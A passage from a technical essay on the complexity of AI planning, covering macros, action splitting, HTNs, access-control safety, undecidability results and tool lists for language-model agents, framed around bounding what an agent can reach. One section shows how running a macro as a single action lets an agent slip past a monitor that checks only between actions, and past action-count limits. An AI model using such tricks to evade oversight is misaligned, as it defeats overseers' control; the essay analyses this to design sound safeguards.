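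The same is true of any macro. If we replace each macro in a plan with the actions it stands for, the plan ends in the same state and uses only permitted actions. Adding macros therefore doesn't change which states the agent can reach, provided it could also run the parts one by one. Erol and colleagues state this as their Composition Theorem in a 1991 report.

They also give a rule for working out a macro's preconditions and effects. Action a can come directly before action b if a makes nothing false that b needs to be true, and nothing true that b needs to be false. Writing pre⁺ for positive preconditions and pre⁻ for negative ones, the macro "a, then b" has

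pre⁺(ab) = pre⁺(a) ∪ (pre⁺(b) \ add(a))

pre⁻(ab) = pre⁻(a) ∪ (pre⁻(b) \ del(a))

add(ab) = add(b) ∪ (add(a) \ del(b))

del(ab) = del(b) ∪ (del(a) \ add(b))

For example, turning on switch 1 requires it to be off, and turning on switch 2 requires switch 1 to be on and switch 2 to be off. The macro that does both requires both switches to be off and turns both on. It doesn't require switch 1 to be on at the start, because its first action turns that switch on.

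### When extra preconditions do no harm

A macro can have more preconditions than any of its parts, so it can break a limit that an easy complexity result depends on. For example, planning is easy when actions only add facts and have at most one precondition, which must be positive. Each action can be drawn as an arrow from its precondition to every fact it makes true, and a plan exists if the arrows lead from the initial state to each goal. An algorithm can check each goal separately, because no action undoes or blocks another.

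Erol and colleagues proved that plan existence for these actions is complete for NLOGSPACE, a class inside P. It contains the problems that an algorithm with lucky guesses can solve using memory proportional to the logarithm of the input size, which is just enough to store a few positions on the map.

Suppose that one action makes a true if p is true, and another makes b true if q is true. A macro that combines them requires both p and q. Adding it to the list of actions breaks the limit of one precondition per action, but an algorithm can ignore the macro because the agent can reach the same states without it. Plan existence therefore stays NLOGSPACE-complete as long as every action with more than one precondition is a composition of other actions on the list.

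In a macro built from these simple actions, each effect depends on at most one precondition, so some actions with two preconditions are not macros of this kind. One example is opening a vault that needs two keys turned, because that single effect depends on both keys.

The same reasoning applies to lists of actions that each have positive preconditions and one effect. Bylander's version of the blocks world has this form, but it doesn't let the agent move a block directly from one tower to another. Erol and colleagues allowed direct moves by adding every composition of two of these actions. Plan existence stays in P, even though each direct move has two effects.

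Finding the length of a shortest plan does become harder. Without direct moves, it's enough to count the moves for each block:

- none, if the block and everything beneath it already match the goal;
- one, if the block must go from the table onto another block, or from a block to the table;
- two, if it must leave one block and end up on another.

With direct moves, the problem is NP-complete. Suppose C is on A and D is on B, and the goal is to have D on A and C on B. This takes four actions without direct moves but only three with them, because the agent can put C on the table, move D straight onto A and then put C on B. In larger puzzles, the agent must choose which blocks to put on the table to make room for the others, and a poor choice makes the plan longer.

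Adding macros can make the shortest plan shorter but never longer, since the agent can still use the original actions. If each macro counts as one action, an upper bound on the length of the shortest plan therefore still holds, but a lower bound may not. A claim like "the agent can't open the valve this year" needs a lower bound.

### A million steps in twenty definitions

Macros can contain other macros. For the switch row, let M(1) be a flip of switch 1, and for each later switch let

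M(i) = M(i − 1), flip i, M(i − 1).

With 20 switches, M(20) is the whole plan of 1,048,575 flips, and the 20 definitions fit on half a page. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2014) presents a version of the puzzle in which turning a switch on and turning it off are separate actions. Each switch then needs two macros, one that turns it on, with all the earlier switches off before and after, and one that turns it off again. The last switch needs only the macro that turns it on, so there are 39 macros in total.

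No planner can write out exponentially many flips in polynomial time, but a planner that uses macros doesn't have to write out each flip. Bäckström and Jonsson report that Giménez and Jonsson found a way to generate macro plans in polynomial time for all of 3S, the class that includes the switch row.

*The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning* (Jonsson, 2014) gives one algorithm for such a planner. The algorithm first deletes every arrow in the causal graph that a longer path makes redundant. The remaining graph must have no cycles, and each variable except the last must have exactly one outgoing arrow. In the switch row, each switch influences all the later ones, but only the arrows between neighbours remain after the deletions.

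The algorithm then finds which combinations of values the later actions and the goal require, and stores the shortest routes between these combinations as macros. For the first three switches in a longer row, the later actions and the goal require only "all off" or "switch 3 on, the others off", so two macros are enough, one in each direction. When the algorithm reaches switch 4, it can use these macros without tracking how the first three switches work.

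Jonsson proved that the algorithm takes polynomial time for several classes of problems, including some whose shortest plans are exponentially long. In the worst case, however, it may have to examine exponentially many states. He also notes that macros can carry over from one problem to another. In the Tower of Hanoi, a planner that has solved the puzzle for n − 1 discs can reuse its macros for n discs and only has to work out how to move the nth.

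A macro plan is also easy to inspect. Suppose we want the 600,000th flip of M(20). M(19) has 524,287 flips, so the one we want is number 75,712 in the second copy of M(19). If we continue this way, looking at 14 definitions in all, we find that it is a flip of switch 7. We can also check that the plan works by applying the composition rule to each definition in turn, without going through every flip.

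Not all long plans have such short descriptions. Bäckström and Jonsson describe a problem with only one possible plan, which goes through every 3SAT formula of a given size. For each formula, the plan tries every assignment of values and then takes one of two actions, depending on whether any assignment satisfied the formula. These actions come at regular intervals, so a short macro plan, which would let someone look up any step quickly, would also let them solve 3SAT quickly. If every solvable problem had a short macro plan, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, meaning all its levels above a certain point would be the same class. Theorists think this is very unlikely.

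A simpler argument leads to nearly the same conclusion. Checking a macro plan takes polynomial time, so a short macro plan is a short proof that a plan exists. If every solvable problem had a short macro plan, plan existence would be in NP, and NP would equal PSPACE.

A library of macros also doesn't make planning easy in general. Bäckström and Jonsson considered adding any polynomial-size information to a list of actions, as long as it doesn't depend on the initial state or the goal. They proved that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no such addition lets a polynomial-time algorithm decide in every case whether a plan exists. Macros can speed up planning considerably in particular domains, but they can also slow it down by giving the planner more actions to consider.

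### Macros that run without interruption

The argument that macros don't let an agent reach any new states is only about the state at the end of a plan. This limitation matters if someone also checks the states along the way.

Suppose a monitor checks a row of three switches after every action and stops the agent if switches 1 and 2 are both on. An agent that flips one switch at a time can turn on switch 1, but the only way forward from there is to turn on switch 2, which triggers the monitor. Now suppose the agent can run M(2) as a single action, so the monitor checks only after M(2) ends. The agent reaches the goal by running M(2), flipping switch 3 and running M(2) again. The monitor sees only 000, 010, 110 and 100, and switches 1 and 2 are not both on in any of these states.

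Limits on the number of actions fail in the same way. If a call to a macro counts as one action, an agent limited to one action can run M(20) and flip switches more than a million times. Both safeguards work only if they apply to the individual flips inside the macro.

### Splitting an action into smaller ones

A designer who worries about powerful actions may decide to allow only small ones. Bäckström and Jonsson show how little this can achieve by replacing an arbitrary action with actions that have one effect each. Suppose the original action moves a box from room A to room B. Four actions can take its place:

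| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Begin | box in A, nothing in progress | "move in progress" becomes true |
| Arrive | move in progress | "box in B" becomes true |
| Leave | move in progress | "box in A" becomes false |
| End | move in progress, box in B, box not in A | "move in progress" becomes false |

While the move is in progress, the agent can't begin any other action. It can't end the move until both effects are in place, and the goal requires that no action is in progress. The agent can therefore achieve the same goals as before. In general, an action with e effects becomes e + 2 smaller actions.

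The Begin action has many preconditions because it must check that none of the original actions is in progress. The three-block puzzle has 18 actions, so its Begin action needs 18 extra preconditions. But a long list of preconditions can be split across several actions by adding extra facts, as in the nested loops of Jonsson and colleagues and the three-action encoding of a Turing machine's steps.

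An agent limited to small actions can still do what a large action would do if it can get the same result through a series of the small actions available to it. If none of those moves boxes, for example, the agent loses the ability to move boxes that a large action would have given it.

The "in progress" facts prevent the small actions from achieving more than the large one. Suppose an agent can transfer money between two accounts, and a designer splits the transfer into two actions, a withdrawal and a deposit. If nothing forces the agent to use both, it can deposit money without withdrawing any, which the original transfer did not allow.

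### What splitting costs

Splitting actions into simpler ones makes plans longer, and Nebel (2000), in *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms*, used this increase in length to compare action languages. He showed that the languages can't be distinguished by complexity class, because deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for all of them, from basic STRIPS to a language with complicated preconditions and state-dependent effects.

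Nebel compares the languages using compilation schemes. A compilation scheme translates lists of actions from one language into another, so that a plan exists for the translated problem exactly when one exists for the original. The translated list must have polynomial size, but the translation may take any amount of time.

The scheme must also translate the actions without using the initial state or the goal. Otherwise it could solve the original problem and output a trivial problem with the same answer, and all the languages would appear equally expressive.

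Nebel then asks how much longer the plans become. If the original plan has L actions, the new one may have at most L + k actions, cL + k actions, or a number of actions polynomial in L and the size of the problem, where c and k are constants.

Negative preconditions are the easiest to remove. The scheme gives each fact an opposite, like the separate facts for "on" and "off" in the switch row, and plans stay the same length.

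Conditional effects, which happen only if some condition holds, are harder to handle. In Nebel's example, running the typesetting program LaTeX on a paper makes its citations correct if a certain bibliography file exists, and incorrect if it doesn't. An ordinary STRIPS action can't do this, because its effects are always the same.

If an action has ten effects with separate conditions, we can replace it with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ordinary actions, one for each combination of true and false conditions. Plans stay the same length, but the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Alternatively, the agent can test the ten conditions one at a time, record the results and then apply the effects, which takes somewhat more than 20 small steps. This requires far fewer actions but lengthens plans by a factor that grows with the number of conditions.

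Nebel proved that no compilation scheme can remove conditional effects if plans may grow only by a constant factor. A rough count suggests why. An action with k independent conditional effects can change the state in 2ᵏ ways, while a sequence of c ordinary actions, chosen from m available ones, can make at most mᶜ different sets of changes. Replacing an action that has 60 conditional effects with three ordinary actions would therefore require about a million available actions, and every three additional conditional effects would double that number.

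Preconditions that contain "or" cause a similar problem. Suppose an action requires approval from Ann or Bob, from Carol or Dan, and so on for ten pairs of people. Writing a separate ordinary action for each way of meeting the requirement again takes 1,024 actions, while checking one pair at a time takes about ten extra steps. In *On the Expressive Power of Planning Formalisms*, Nebel confirmed Bäckström's conjecture that preconditions of this form make STRIPS more expressive.

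The table summarises what ordinary STRIPS actions can replace when the agent knows the state completely.

| Feature | Plans longer by a constant | Plans longer by a constant factor | Plans longer by a polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative preconditions | yes | yes | yes |
| Conditional effects | no | no | yes |
| Arbitrary logical formulas as preconditions | no | no | yes |

Forbidding any of these features therefore slows an agent down but doesn't necessarily put a goal out of reach. Claims about time depend on the size of the slowdown. If each original action becomes at most 20 small ones, and every plan of small actions for some goal has at least 2,000 steps, then every plan of original actions for that goal has at least 100 steps.

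### Rules that act on their own

So far, every change has been an effect listed in an action's description. In practice, one change may set off others. For example, deleting a customer's record from a database may also delete all of that customer's orders. Rules that trigger these further changes can make planning hard even if the actions are as simple as possible.

Bylander studied planning with definite Horn rules, which have the form "if all these facts are true, then this other fact is true". After every action, the state must again obey the rules. If several changes would achieve this, a fixed priority order determines which facts stay as they were.

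Planning is easy when actions have no preconditions and each makes a single fact true, but adding definite Horn rules makes deciding whether a plan exists PSPACE-complete. The proof starts from ordinary actions with two preconditions and two effects, and encodes those preconditions and effects in the rules.

Suppose the original action unloads a parcel. It requires the parcel to be in the van and the van to be at the shop, and it moves the parcel from the van to the shop. Bylander's method replaces it with two buttons, "prepare" and "finish", which the agent can press at any time. The rules do the rest:

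- If the agent has pressed "prepare", the parcel is in the van and the van is at the shop, then the unloading is ready.
- If the agent has pressed "finish" and the unloading is ready, then the parcel is in the shop.
- If the agent has pressed "finish", the unloading is ready and the parcel is in the van, then an impossible fact is true.

The impossible fact is false at the start, and keeping it false has the highest priority. So when the agent presses "finish", the parcel can't stay in the van. Similar rules cancel one button when the agent presses another, so the agent can't combine parts of different actions. If the parcel or the van is in the wrong place when the agent presses "prepare", the unloading doesn't become ready and "finish" achieves nothing.

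Pressing the buttons removes the parcel from the van, even though neither button has an effect that makes a fact false. A check of the actions alone would therefore class both as add-only and put this agent in one of the easiest rows of the table.

Rules that connect only two facts, such as "if the pump is running, the light is on", are easier to handle because an action's indirect effects are the same in every state where the agent can apply it. We can therefore add them to the action's list of effects and drop the rules. Planning is then easy if the actions have no preconditions. But Bylander shows that with these rules, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete if each action has one precondition and one listed effect, because that effect can produce many others through the rules.

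### Task hierarchies

A macro always stands for the same sequence of actions, whereas a task in a hierarchical task network (HTN) can be carried out in different ways. An HTN planner starts with tasks to carry out instead of a goal state, and has one or more methods for breaking each task into smaller ones. For example, a task "deliver everything" might have one method that does nothing and another that delivers one parcel and then repeats the task. The planner keeps choosing methods until only permitted actions remain.

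Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved in *HTN Planning: Complexity and Expressivity* (1994) that plan existence is undecidable for HTNs in general. This holds even when there are only finitely many facts and states, because tasks that contain themselves can make the list of unfinished tasks grow without limit, and this list acts as extra memory.

The proof uses context-free grammars, which are sets of rewriting rules that generate strings of symbols. No algorithm can always determine whether two grammars share a string. We can turn each grammar into a task whose methods follow its rules, so that carrying out the task spells out a string. The preconditions force the agent to alternate between the two tasks and use the same symbol in each. The agent can finish both tasks only if the grammars share a string.

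The problem becomes decidable if no task can contain itself, either directly or through its subtasks. It is also decidable if every method puts its subtasks in a fixed order, because the agent then can't interleave two tasks.

However, HTNs don't let an agent reach any new states. Whatever methods the planner chooses, the result is a sequence of permitted actions, which the agent could also carry out without the hierarchy. If no sequence of actions opens the valve, no task network built from those actions opens it either. The hierarchy can only rule out sequences, and the undecidable question is which ones it leaves. We can avoid this question by analysing the actions alone, but this may raise a false alarm about a state that the agent could reach only through sequences the hierarchy rules out.

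### Commands that bundle several operations

In access control, limiting the size of single actions can make a large difference. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman described a computer system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". To change the table, a command first checks that certain rights are present, then carries out one or more primitive operations. Each operation adds or removes a right, or creates or destroys a row or column.

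Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into an access-matrix cell that didn't have it. They proved that an algorithm can always answer this if each command carries out a single primitive operation, but that the question is undecidable if commands may combine several.

With single operations, someone who wants to obtain a right never benefits from removing one, because commands check only that rights are present. They can leave out every command that removes or destroys something. They also need at most one new row and column, since anything they could do with several newly created users they could do with one that has all the same rights. Every remaining command adds a right that wasn't there before. For g rights, s rows and o columns, a shortest sequence therefore has at most

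g(s + 1)(o + 1) + 1

commands. With four rights, three users and ten objects, this is 177, so an exhaustive search will always end.

Both parts of this argument fail for bundled commands. A single command can create a new user, link it to the last user in a chain and move the "last" mark to the new one. The chain can then serve as the tape of a Turing machine and grow whenever the machine needs more space. An attacker can't keep the old mark, because the command that adds the new one also removes it. The attacker also can't merge the new users into one, because each has its own place in the chain.

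The same contrast appears in Bylander's table, where allowing a second effect per action takes planning with positive preconditions from P to PSPACE-complete, because the agent can no longer gain something without also losing something. The access-control problem is undecidable, rather than just hard, because new users and objects can be created.

The result that packaging adds no reach assumes that the agent may also use the parts separately. It doesn't conflict with the findings here, because a system with bundled commands may permit the bundle and forbid its parts. These findings don't show that small actions are safe in general. Limiting each command to one operation helps here because commands can't check that a right is absent. Each action in the switch row also has one effect, but the preconditions check for both "on" and "off", and the plans are exponentially long.

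### Limits that survive composition

To find out whether a limit on single actions also limits plans, we can ask whether two changes that each obey it always add up to a change that obeys it. Write R(s, t) if the limit allows a change from state s to state t. The limit survives composition if it allows the agent to change nothing, so that R(s, s) always holds, and if

R(s, t) and R(t, u) together imply R(s, u).

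If every permitted action obeys such a limit, so does every plan, however long. The first action takes the agent from the initial state s₀ to a state s₁, and the second takes it from s₁ to a state s₂. Since R(s₀, s₁) and R(s₁, s₂) both hold, R(s₀, s₂) holds by transitivity. Repeating this step for each later action shows that R also holds between s₀ and the final state.

| Limit on each action | What two actions can do | Does it survive? |
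|---|---|---|
| Makes no fact false | still make no fact false | yes |
| Never lowers a counter | still not lower it | yes |
| Leaves the total in two accounts unchanged | still leave it unchanged | yes |
| Never touches switch 21 | still not touch it | yes |
| Changes at most two facts | change four facts | no |
| Spends at most £10 | spend £20 | no |

A limit on the number of preconditions fails the test too, because a macro of two actions with two preconditions each can have four.

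We can sometimes replace a limit that fails over many steps with one that holds. If an agent may spend at most £10 at a time, it can still spend any amount in enough steps. If we instead give it a budget that every purchase reduces and no action can increase, no sequence of purchases can exceed that budget.

Conserved quantities can be less obvious. In the 15-puzzle, fifteen numbered tiles slide around a four-by-four tray with one empty space. Each move preserves a quantity that depends on the order of the tiles and the position of the space, so the agent can reach only half of the roughly 21 trillion arrangements. For example, no sequence of moves swaps tiles 14 and 15 and leaves everything else in place.

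A limit of this kind is usually quick to check, because we can check each action separately. Finding one that excludes the bad state is harder. An add-only agent may still be able to open a valve, since opening it only adds a fact. Forbidding every action that touches the valve would prevent this, but it may also prevent the agent from doing its job.

In principle, a suitable limit exists for every unreachable bad state. If R(s, t) means "some sequence of permitted actions leads from s to t", then R passes the test and excludes exactly the states the agent can't reach. But writing R down may take exponential space, and checking whether it excludes a particular state is the original planning problem.

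The check must cover the smallest steps the agent can take separately and any changes those steps set off. A transfer between two accounts leaves their total unchanged, but an agent that can deposit money without withdrawing it from the other account can still change the total. An action that lists no negative effects can still make facts false through a rule, as Bylander's "finish" button does.

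## Checking the model against the actions the agent really has

The results so far hold for a model with finitely many facts, a known initial state, actions with certain effects and no other agents. Most real agents violate at least one of these assumptions. Some violations only make plans longer or harder to find, but others remove the bounds entirely, so we need to check each assumption separately.

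### Actions with many parameters

Most of the complexity tables above apply to ground actions, and listing these takes a lot of computation when schemas have many parameters. With ten objects, a one-place fact such as clean(x) stands for 10 ground facts, a two-place fact such as on(x, y) for 100, a three-place fact such as "x sent y to z" for 1,000, and a ten-place fact for 10 billion.

If a designer fixes the schemas and only the objects vary, as in the blocks world, the number of parameters is fixed too, so a program can list all the ground actions in polynomial time. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian conclude in *On the Complexity of Domain-Independent Planning* that plan existence is then in PSPACE. They also show that planning with some fixed sets of schemas is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, so fixing the schemas doesn't necessarily make planning easy.

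The complexity is different if the schemas are part of the input, for example because users can add tools with any number of parameters. The table compares the three cases. NEXPTIME, which lies between EXPTIME and EXPSPACE, contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

| What each action may have | Ground actions | Fixed schemas | Schemas in the input |
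|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | PSPACE-complete | in PSPACE | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Any preconditions, add-only | NP-complete | in NP | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Positive preconditions, add-only | in P | in P | EXPTIME-complete |
| At most one precondition, positive, add-only | NLOGSPACE-complete | in NLOGSPACE | PSPACE-complete |

The problems in the last column are harder because a short list of schemas can stand for exponentially many ground actions. Even when an agent's actions only add facts, its shortest plans can then be exponentially long.

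Without the add-only restriction, shortest plans can be doubly exponential in length. To see how, take a Turing machine that counts in binary, and name each of its memory cells with a string of n binary digits. A single n-place fact then covers 2ⁿ cells, and n schemas are enough to move the head from any cell to the next. For n = 3 they are:

- from (x, y, 0) to (x, y, 1)
- from (x, 0, 1) to (x, 1, 0)
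- from (0, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 0)

Since x and y can each be 0 or 1, these three schemas cover all seven moves between neighbouring cells. Counting from all zeros to all ones in eight cells takes at least 2⁸ − 1 = 255 steps. With n = 6, the machine has 64 cells and needs at least 18 quintillion steps. With n = 10, the number of steps has 309 digits, but the schemas still fit on a few pages.

Oddly, with schemas in the input, bounded plan existence is only NEXPTIME-complete, so it is no harder than plan existence and probably easier. As Erol and colleagues explain, a limit of k actions, written in the usual way, can only be exponentially large, so it excludes the doubly exponential plans. With ground actions, the limit makes no such difference, because the shortest plans are at most exponentially long.

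### Actions that create new objects

So far the supply of objects has been finite. Now suppose an agent can copy any file, and every copy is itself a file. One schema with a function symbol can describe this. If file(x) is true, the action makes file(copy(x)) true. From one report, the agent can make copy(report), copy(copy(report)) and so on. The number of states is infinite, so the bound of 2ⁿ − 1 no longer applies.

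Erol and colleagues show that plan existence is undecidable with function symbols, even if no action makes a fact false and every action has at most one precondition, which must be positive. For ground actions, the same restrictions make plan existence one of the easiest problems in the tables.

One precondition is enough because a single fact can now describe the entire memory of a computer. Let machine(q, L, R) mean that a Turing machine is in state q, with the symbols in L to the left of its head and the symbols in R under and to the right of it. L and R are nested terms, which can grow without limit. Writing 1·R for a 1 followed by R, the earlier step that turns a 1 into a 0 and carries to the next cell is the action

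machine(carry, L, 1·R) → machine(carry, 0·L, R).

Old facts stay true after each step, but they cause no errors because each one describes a situation the machine was in. The agent can make a fact of the form machine(accept, L, R) true exactly when the machine accepts its input. An algorithm for planning would therefore solve the halting problem.

Erol and colleagues reached the result by way of logic programming, in which a program is a list of rules for proving facts. If an action makes A true and requires B₁ to Bₙ, they turn it into the rule

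A if B₁ and B₂ and … and Bₙ.

Facts in the initial state become rules with no conditions. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian's *When is Planning Decidable?* proves that, for add-only actions with positive preconditions, an agent can achieve a goal exactly when the goal follows from these rules. Known results about logic programs, including undecidability, then carry over to planning.

The translation fails when actions have negative preconditions. Suppose an agent can enter a room while the alarm is off, and can turn the alarm on if there is power. Initially, there is power and the alarm is off, so the agent can walk in. But logic programming treats "the alarm is off" as "the rules don't prove that the alarm is on". Since there is power, the rules prove that the alarm is on, so they don't prove that the agent can enter.

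Erol and colleagues show that even when the action list and initial state are fixed, for some of them no algorithm can decide which goals the agent can achieve. One of the decidable cases they identify has add-only actions with positive preconditions, and every fact can be assigned a level so that each action needs only facts at lower levels than the ones it makes true. In the copying example, the level could be the number of times "copy" appears. To achieve file(copy(copy(report))), the agent needs file(copy(report)), which in turn needs file(report), so a backwards search ends after two steps. The goal must have a maximum level for this to work. "Some file is secret" has none, because the file could be the result of any number of copies.

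### What Chapman proved

The undecidability of planning goes back to two theorems that David Chapman published in 1987, and researchers later disagreed about what they meant.

In his first theorem, Chapman translated Turing machines into the language of his planner, TWEAK. The translation used one constant for each cell of an infinite tape and facts about which cells were neighbours, so the initial state contained infinitely many facts. Chapman recognised this as a weakness. He thought planning might be decidable with a finite initial state but wasn't sure, because an action could introduce a new constant if its effects included something that wasn't in its preconditions.

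Chapman's second theorem states that planning is undecidable, even with a finite initial state, if an action's effects depend on the situation where the agent takes it. Some researchers attributed this undecidability to conditional effects. Erol and colleagues point out that it comes from the infinitely many terms that Chapman's proof needs for its two unbounded counters. With finitely many terms, we can replace each action that has conditional effects with several ordinary ones, and planning is decidable.

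Erol and colleagues first answered Chapman's open question by saying that planning with a finite initial state is undecidable whenever the supply of names is infinite. Their 1995 article settled the question by narrowing this answer for the case in which the names are plain constants and there are no function symbols. In that case, planning is decidable if actions only add facts and have only positive preconditions, but undecidable if actions may make facts false or have negative preconditions.

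As in the access-control model, if actions check only that facts are true and never make facts false, a second new name doesn't let the agent do anything more. But a negative precondition can require a name that nobody has used yet, so the agent must keep new objects separate.

Limiting the number of actions in a plan can make planning decidable again, but the check may still be very slow. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (Sharafi and Shahbazi, 2026) studies actions that add and remove facts in a knowledge base and may create new individuals. Logical rules determine what else follows from each change. In this setting, it is decidable whether a plan exists within a given length, but the worst cases take at least doubly exponential time. Even checking one state for contradictions is that hard, because the rules can be very complicated.

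### Numbers without limits

A number with no upper limit, such as an account balance or a count of messages, also makes the state space infinite. Malte Helmert showed in 2002 that planning with such numbers is undecidable in general. *Planning over Integers* (Gnad, Helmert and colleagues, 2023) shows that it stays undecidable when actions can only compare a number with a constant and add a constant to it. This holds even for problems with only two numbers and one variable with finitely many values.

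They use a type of problem named after the mathematician Lothar Collatz. He conjectured that you can start with any positive whole number and always reach 1 by repeating one step: if the number is even, you halve it, and if it is odd, you triple it and add one.

The agent can triple or halve a number by adding constants over several steps. Suppose the main number is 7 and a second number, the buffer, is 0. The agent proceeds as follows.

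| Actions | Main number | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 0 |
| Three times: take 2 from the main number, add 1 to the buffer | 1 | 3 |
| Record that the number is odd, add 2 to the main number | 3 | 3 |
| Three times: add 6 to the main number, take 1 from the buffer | 21 | 0 |
| Add 1 to the main number, clear the record | 22 | 0 |

The remainder of 1 after the subtractions shows that 7 is odd. The finite variable stores this while the agent computes 3 × 7 + 1 = 22 in eight actions. Only one action applies at every point, so the agent can't depart from the computation.

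John Conway proved in 1987 that for some rule of this kind, with more cases and other constants, no algorithm can determine for every starting number whether it leads to 1. Since the agent can follow any such rule, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the agent can reach its goal.

*Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) proves that planning with these simple actions is decidable if the problem has exactly two numeric variables and no other variables. Adding a single finite variable makes it undecidable.

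If every number has a lower and an upper limit, the state space is finite again. A counter that stops at one million can be represented with only 20 true-or-false facts. A hard limit on spending or on the number of messages therefore restricts the agent directly and also makes its other behaviour easier to analyse. The limit must exist in the real system as well as in the model.

### Hidden information

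An agent that doesn't know the current state may need a plan that works in every state it could be in. Suppose an agent can't see three switches and wants them all off. If it has an action that turns each switch off, it can take all three actions and be certain of success. If it can only flip each switch to its other position, no sequence of actions is certain to work, though the agent might pick one that works by luck.

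A planner for such an agent must track the set of states still possible. With n facts there are 2ⁿ states and 2 to the power of 2ⁿ sets of states. In *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, Haslum and Jonsson show that a shortest plan never needs more actions than there are such sets, because any actions that lead from a set back to the same set can be cut. They also prove that deciding whether a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete when the agent can observe nothing and the effects of its actions may depend on the state.

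Another proof, in Rintanen's *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (2004), shows why hidden information is so powerful. An exponentially long tape has too many cells for a polynomial number of facts to describe. Rintanen's model therefore tracks the contents of only one cell, and the agent doesn't know which one. The plan fails if it uses the wrong symbol for that cell. Since the plan must work whichever cell is tracked, it must use the correct symbol for every cell on the tape.

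Haslum and Jonsson show that planning remains PSPACE-complete even when the initial state is uncertain, provided that the actions are deterministic and their effects don't depend on the state. Their algorithm can summarise the effect of a whole sequence of actions without storing the sequence, and the uncertainty never grows. Deciding whether a polynomially long plan exists is also in PSPACE, since an algorithm can write down a candidate plan and check its possible outcomes one by one.

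If actions have uncertain outcomes and the agent can observe something, a plan may need branches. The table shows how the complexity rises when the plan must be certain to reach the goal. 2-EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time.

| What the agent knows | Plan existence |
|---|---|
| Initial state known, outcomes certain | PSPACE-complete |
| Sees the whole state, outcomes uncertain | EXPTIME-complete |
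| Sees nothing, initial state or outcomes uncertain | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Sees part of the state, outcomes uncertain | 2-EXPTIME-complete |

When the agent can see the whole state, an algorithm can list the exponentially many states and find a suitable action for each in exponential time. When the agent sees only part of the state, the algorithm has to do the same for sets of states, which takes doubly exponential time.

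### A given chance of success

The table covers plans that are guaranteed to succeed. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that plan existence is undecidable when the agent observes nothing and needs only a minimum probability of success, such as 90%.

Suppose an agent can pull a lever that opens a valve with probability one half, and can't see whether it worked. Ten pulls open the valve with a probability of about 99.9%, and fourteen are needed for 99.99%. We can calculate how many pulls are enough here, but when many actions interact, there is no general way to calculate from the required probability how long a plan may need to be. A search that hasn't found a plan therefore never reaches a length at which we can safely stop it.

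Rintanen explains that requiring a plan to always succeed makes the problem different because the planner only needs to consider which outcomes are possible, so it tracks a finite number of sets of states. If the plan must succeed with a given probability, the planner has to track how likely each state is, and there are infinitely many ways to assign probabilities to states. Rintanen also notes that this probabilistic problem is undecidable for every required probability strictly between 0 and 1. It becomes decidable if the agent can see the whole state or if plans can be at most exponentially long.

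We therefore can't expect an algorithm to settle a claim such as "the agent has less than a 1% chance of opening the valve, whatever it does" unless there is a limit on the number of actions or the agent has some other special feature.

### When a bad state only has to be possible

Someone who wants to keep an agent out of a bad state can often avoid these harder problems by checking only whether any sequence of actions and outcomes leads there. The agent doesn't need a reliable plan to do damage, because it can reach the state by accident.

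To find out whether the agent can reach the bad state, we can replace each uncertain action with several certain ones, one for each possible outcome, and let the agent choose among them. We also let it choose any possible initial state. What the agent can observe no longer matters, because we are asking only what can happen. This is an ordinary planning problem, so it is in PSPACE as long as the list of outcomes isn't too long. If no plan reaches the bad state, the agent can't get there by planning or by luck.

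The blind agent that can only flip switches might turn off all three, as the check for possible outcomes correctly shows. An analysis of reliable plans would rule this out because the agent has no plan that is certain to work.

The check also gives a valid lower bound on plan length. If the agent needs at least 1,000 actions even when it can choose every outcome, it needs at least 1,000 when chance decides. An upper bound from the check may not hold, because an unlucky agent may have to retry many times. The check can also be too pessimistic, since it treats a one-in-a-billion outcome like any other.

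### Other agents and changing environments

In the classical model, an agent with three reachable states never needs more than two actions to reach a goal. It may need more if the environment's response depends on earlier states and actions. In *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*, Stewart studies agents in an environment modelled as a program that takes the whole history of states and actions and returns a set of possible next states. The agent must reach a goal within a given number of steps, whichever of these states occur.

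Stewart proves that deciding whether some agent can do this is PSPACE-complete even with two actions and three environment states. The two actions, "left" and "right", choose branches in the computation of a Turing machine. The environment's program uses the history to calculate which point the computation has reached. The three visible states reveal very little of this, so the number of states is almost no guide to how complicated the agent's task is. Similarly, a web service with two buttons and three possible messages on the screen may have a large database behind it.

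Several agents working together can also be hard to analyse, even if they share a goal. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for two or more agents is NEXPTIME-complete when each agent sees only part of the state and the number of steps is limited. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXPTIME-complete problem. Planning is this hard because each agent must choose its actions using only its own observations. If an agent takes ten actions and makes one of two observations between each action and the next, it may have to act after any of 1,023 histories. With two possible actions, it has 2¹⁰²³ policies to choose from, and the right choice depends on the other agents' policies.

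To check which states are possible, we can again simplify by putting all the agents' actions into one list and treating them as the actions of a single agent that sees everything. This can only overestimate what the agents can do together. It works well for ten copies of the same agent, but not for people, because nobody can list everything a person might do.

### The tools of a language-model agent

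A language-model agent usually acts by calling tools, and its designers can often list them on one page. For example, an office assistant might work with 20 files and have four tools.

| Tool | Permitted parameters | Ground actions | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| move(file, folder) | 20 files, 5 folders | 100 | none |
| label(file, colour) | 20 files, 3 colours | 60 | none |
| send(template, colleague) | 10 templates, 8 colleagues | 80 | none |
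| run(script) | any text | unlimited | breaks it |

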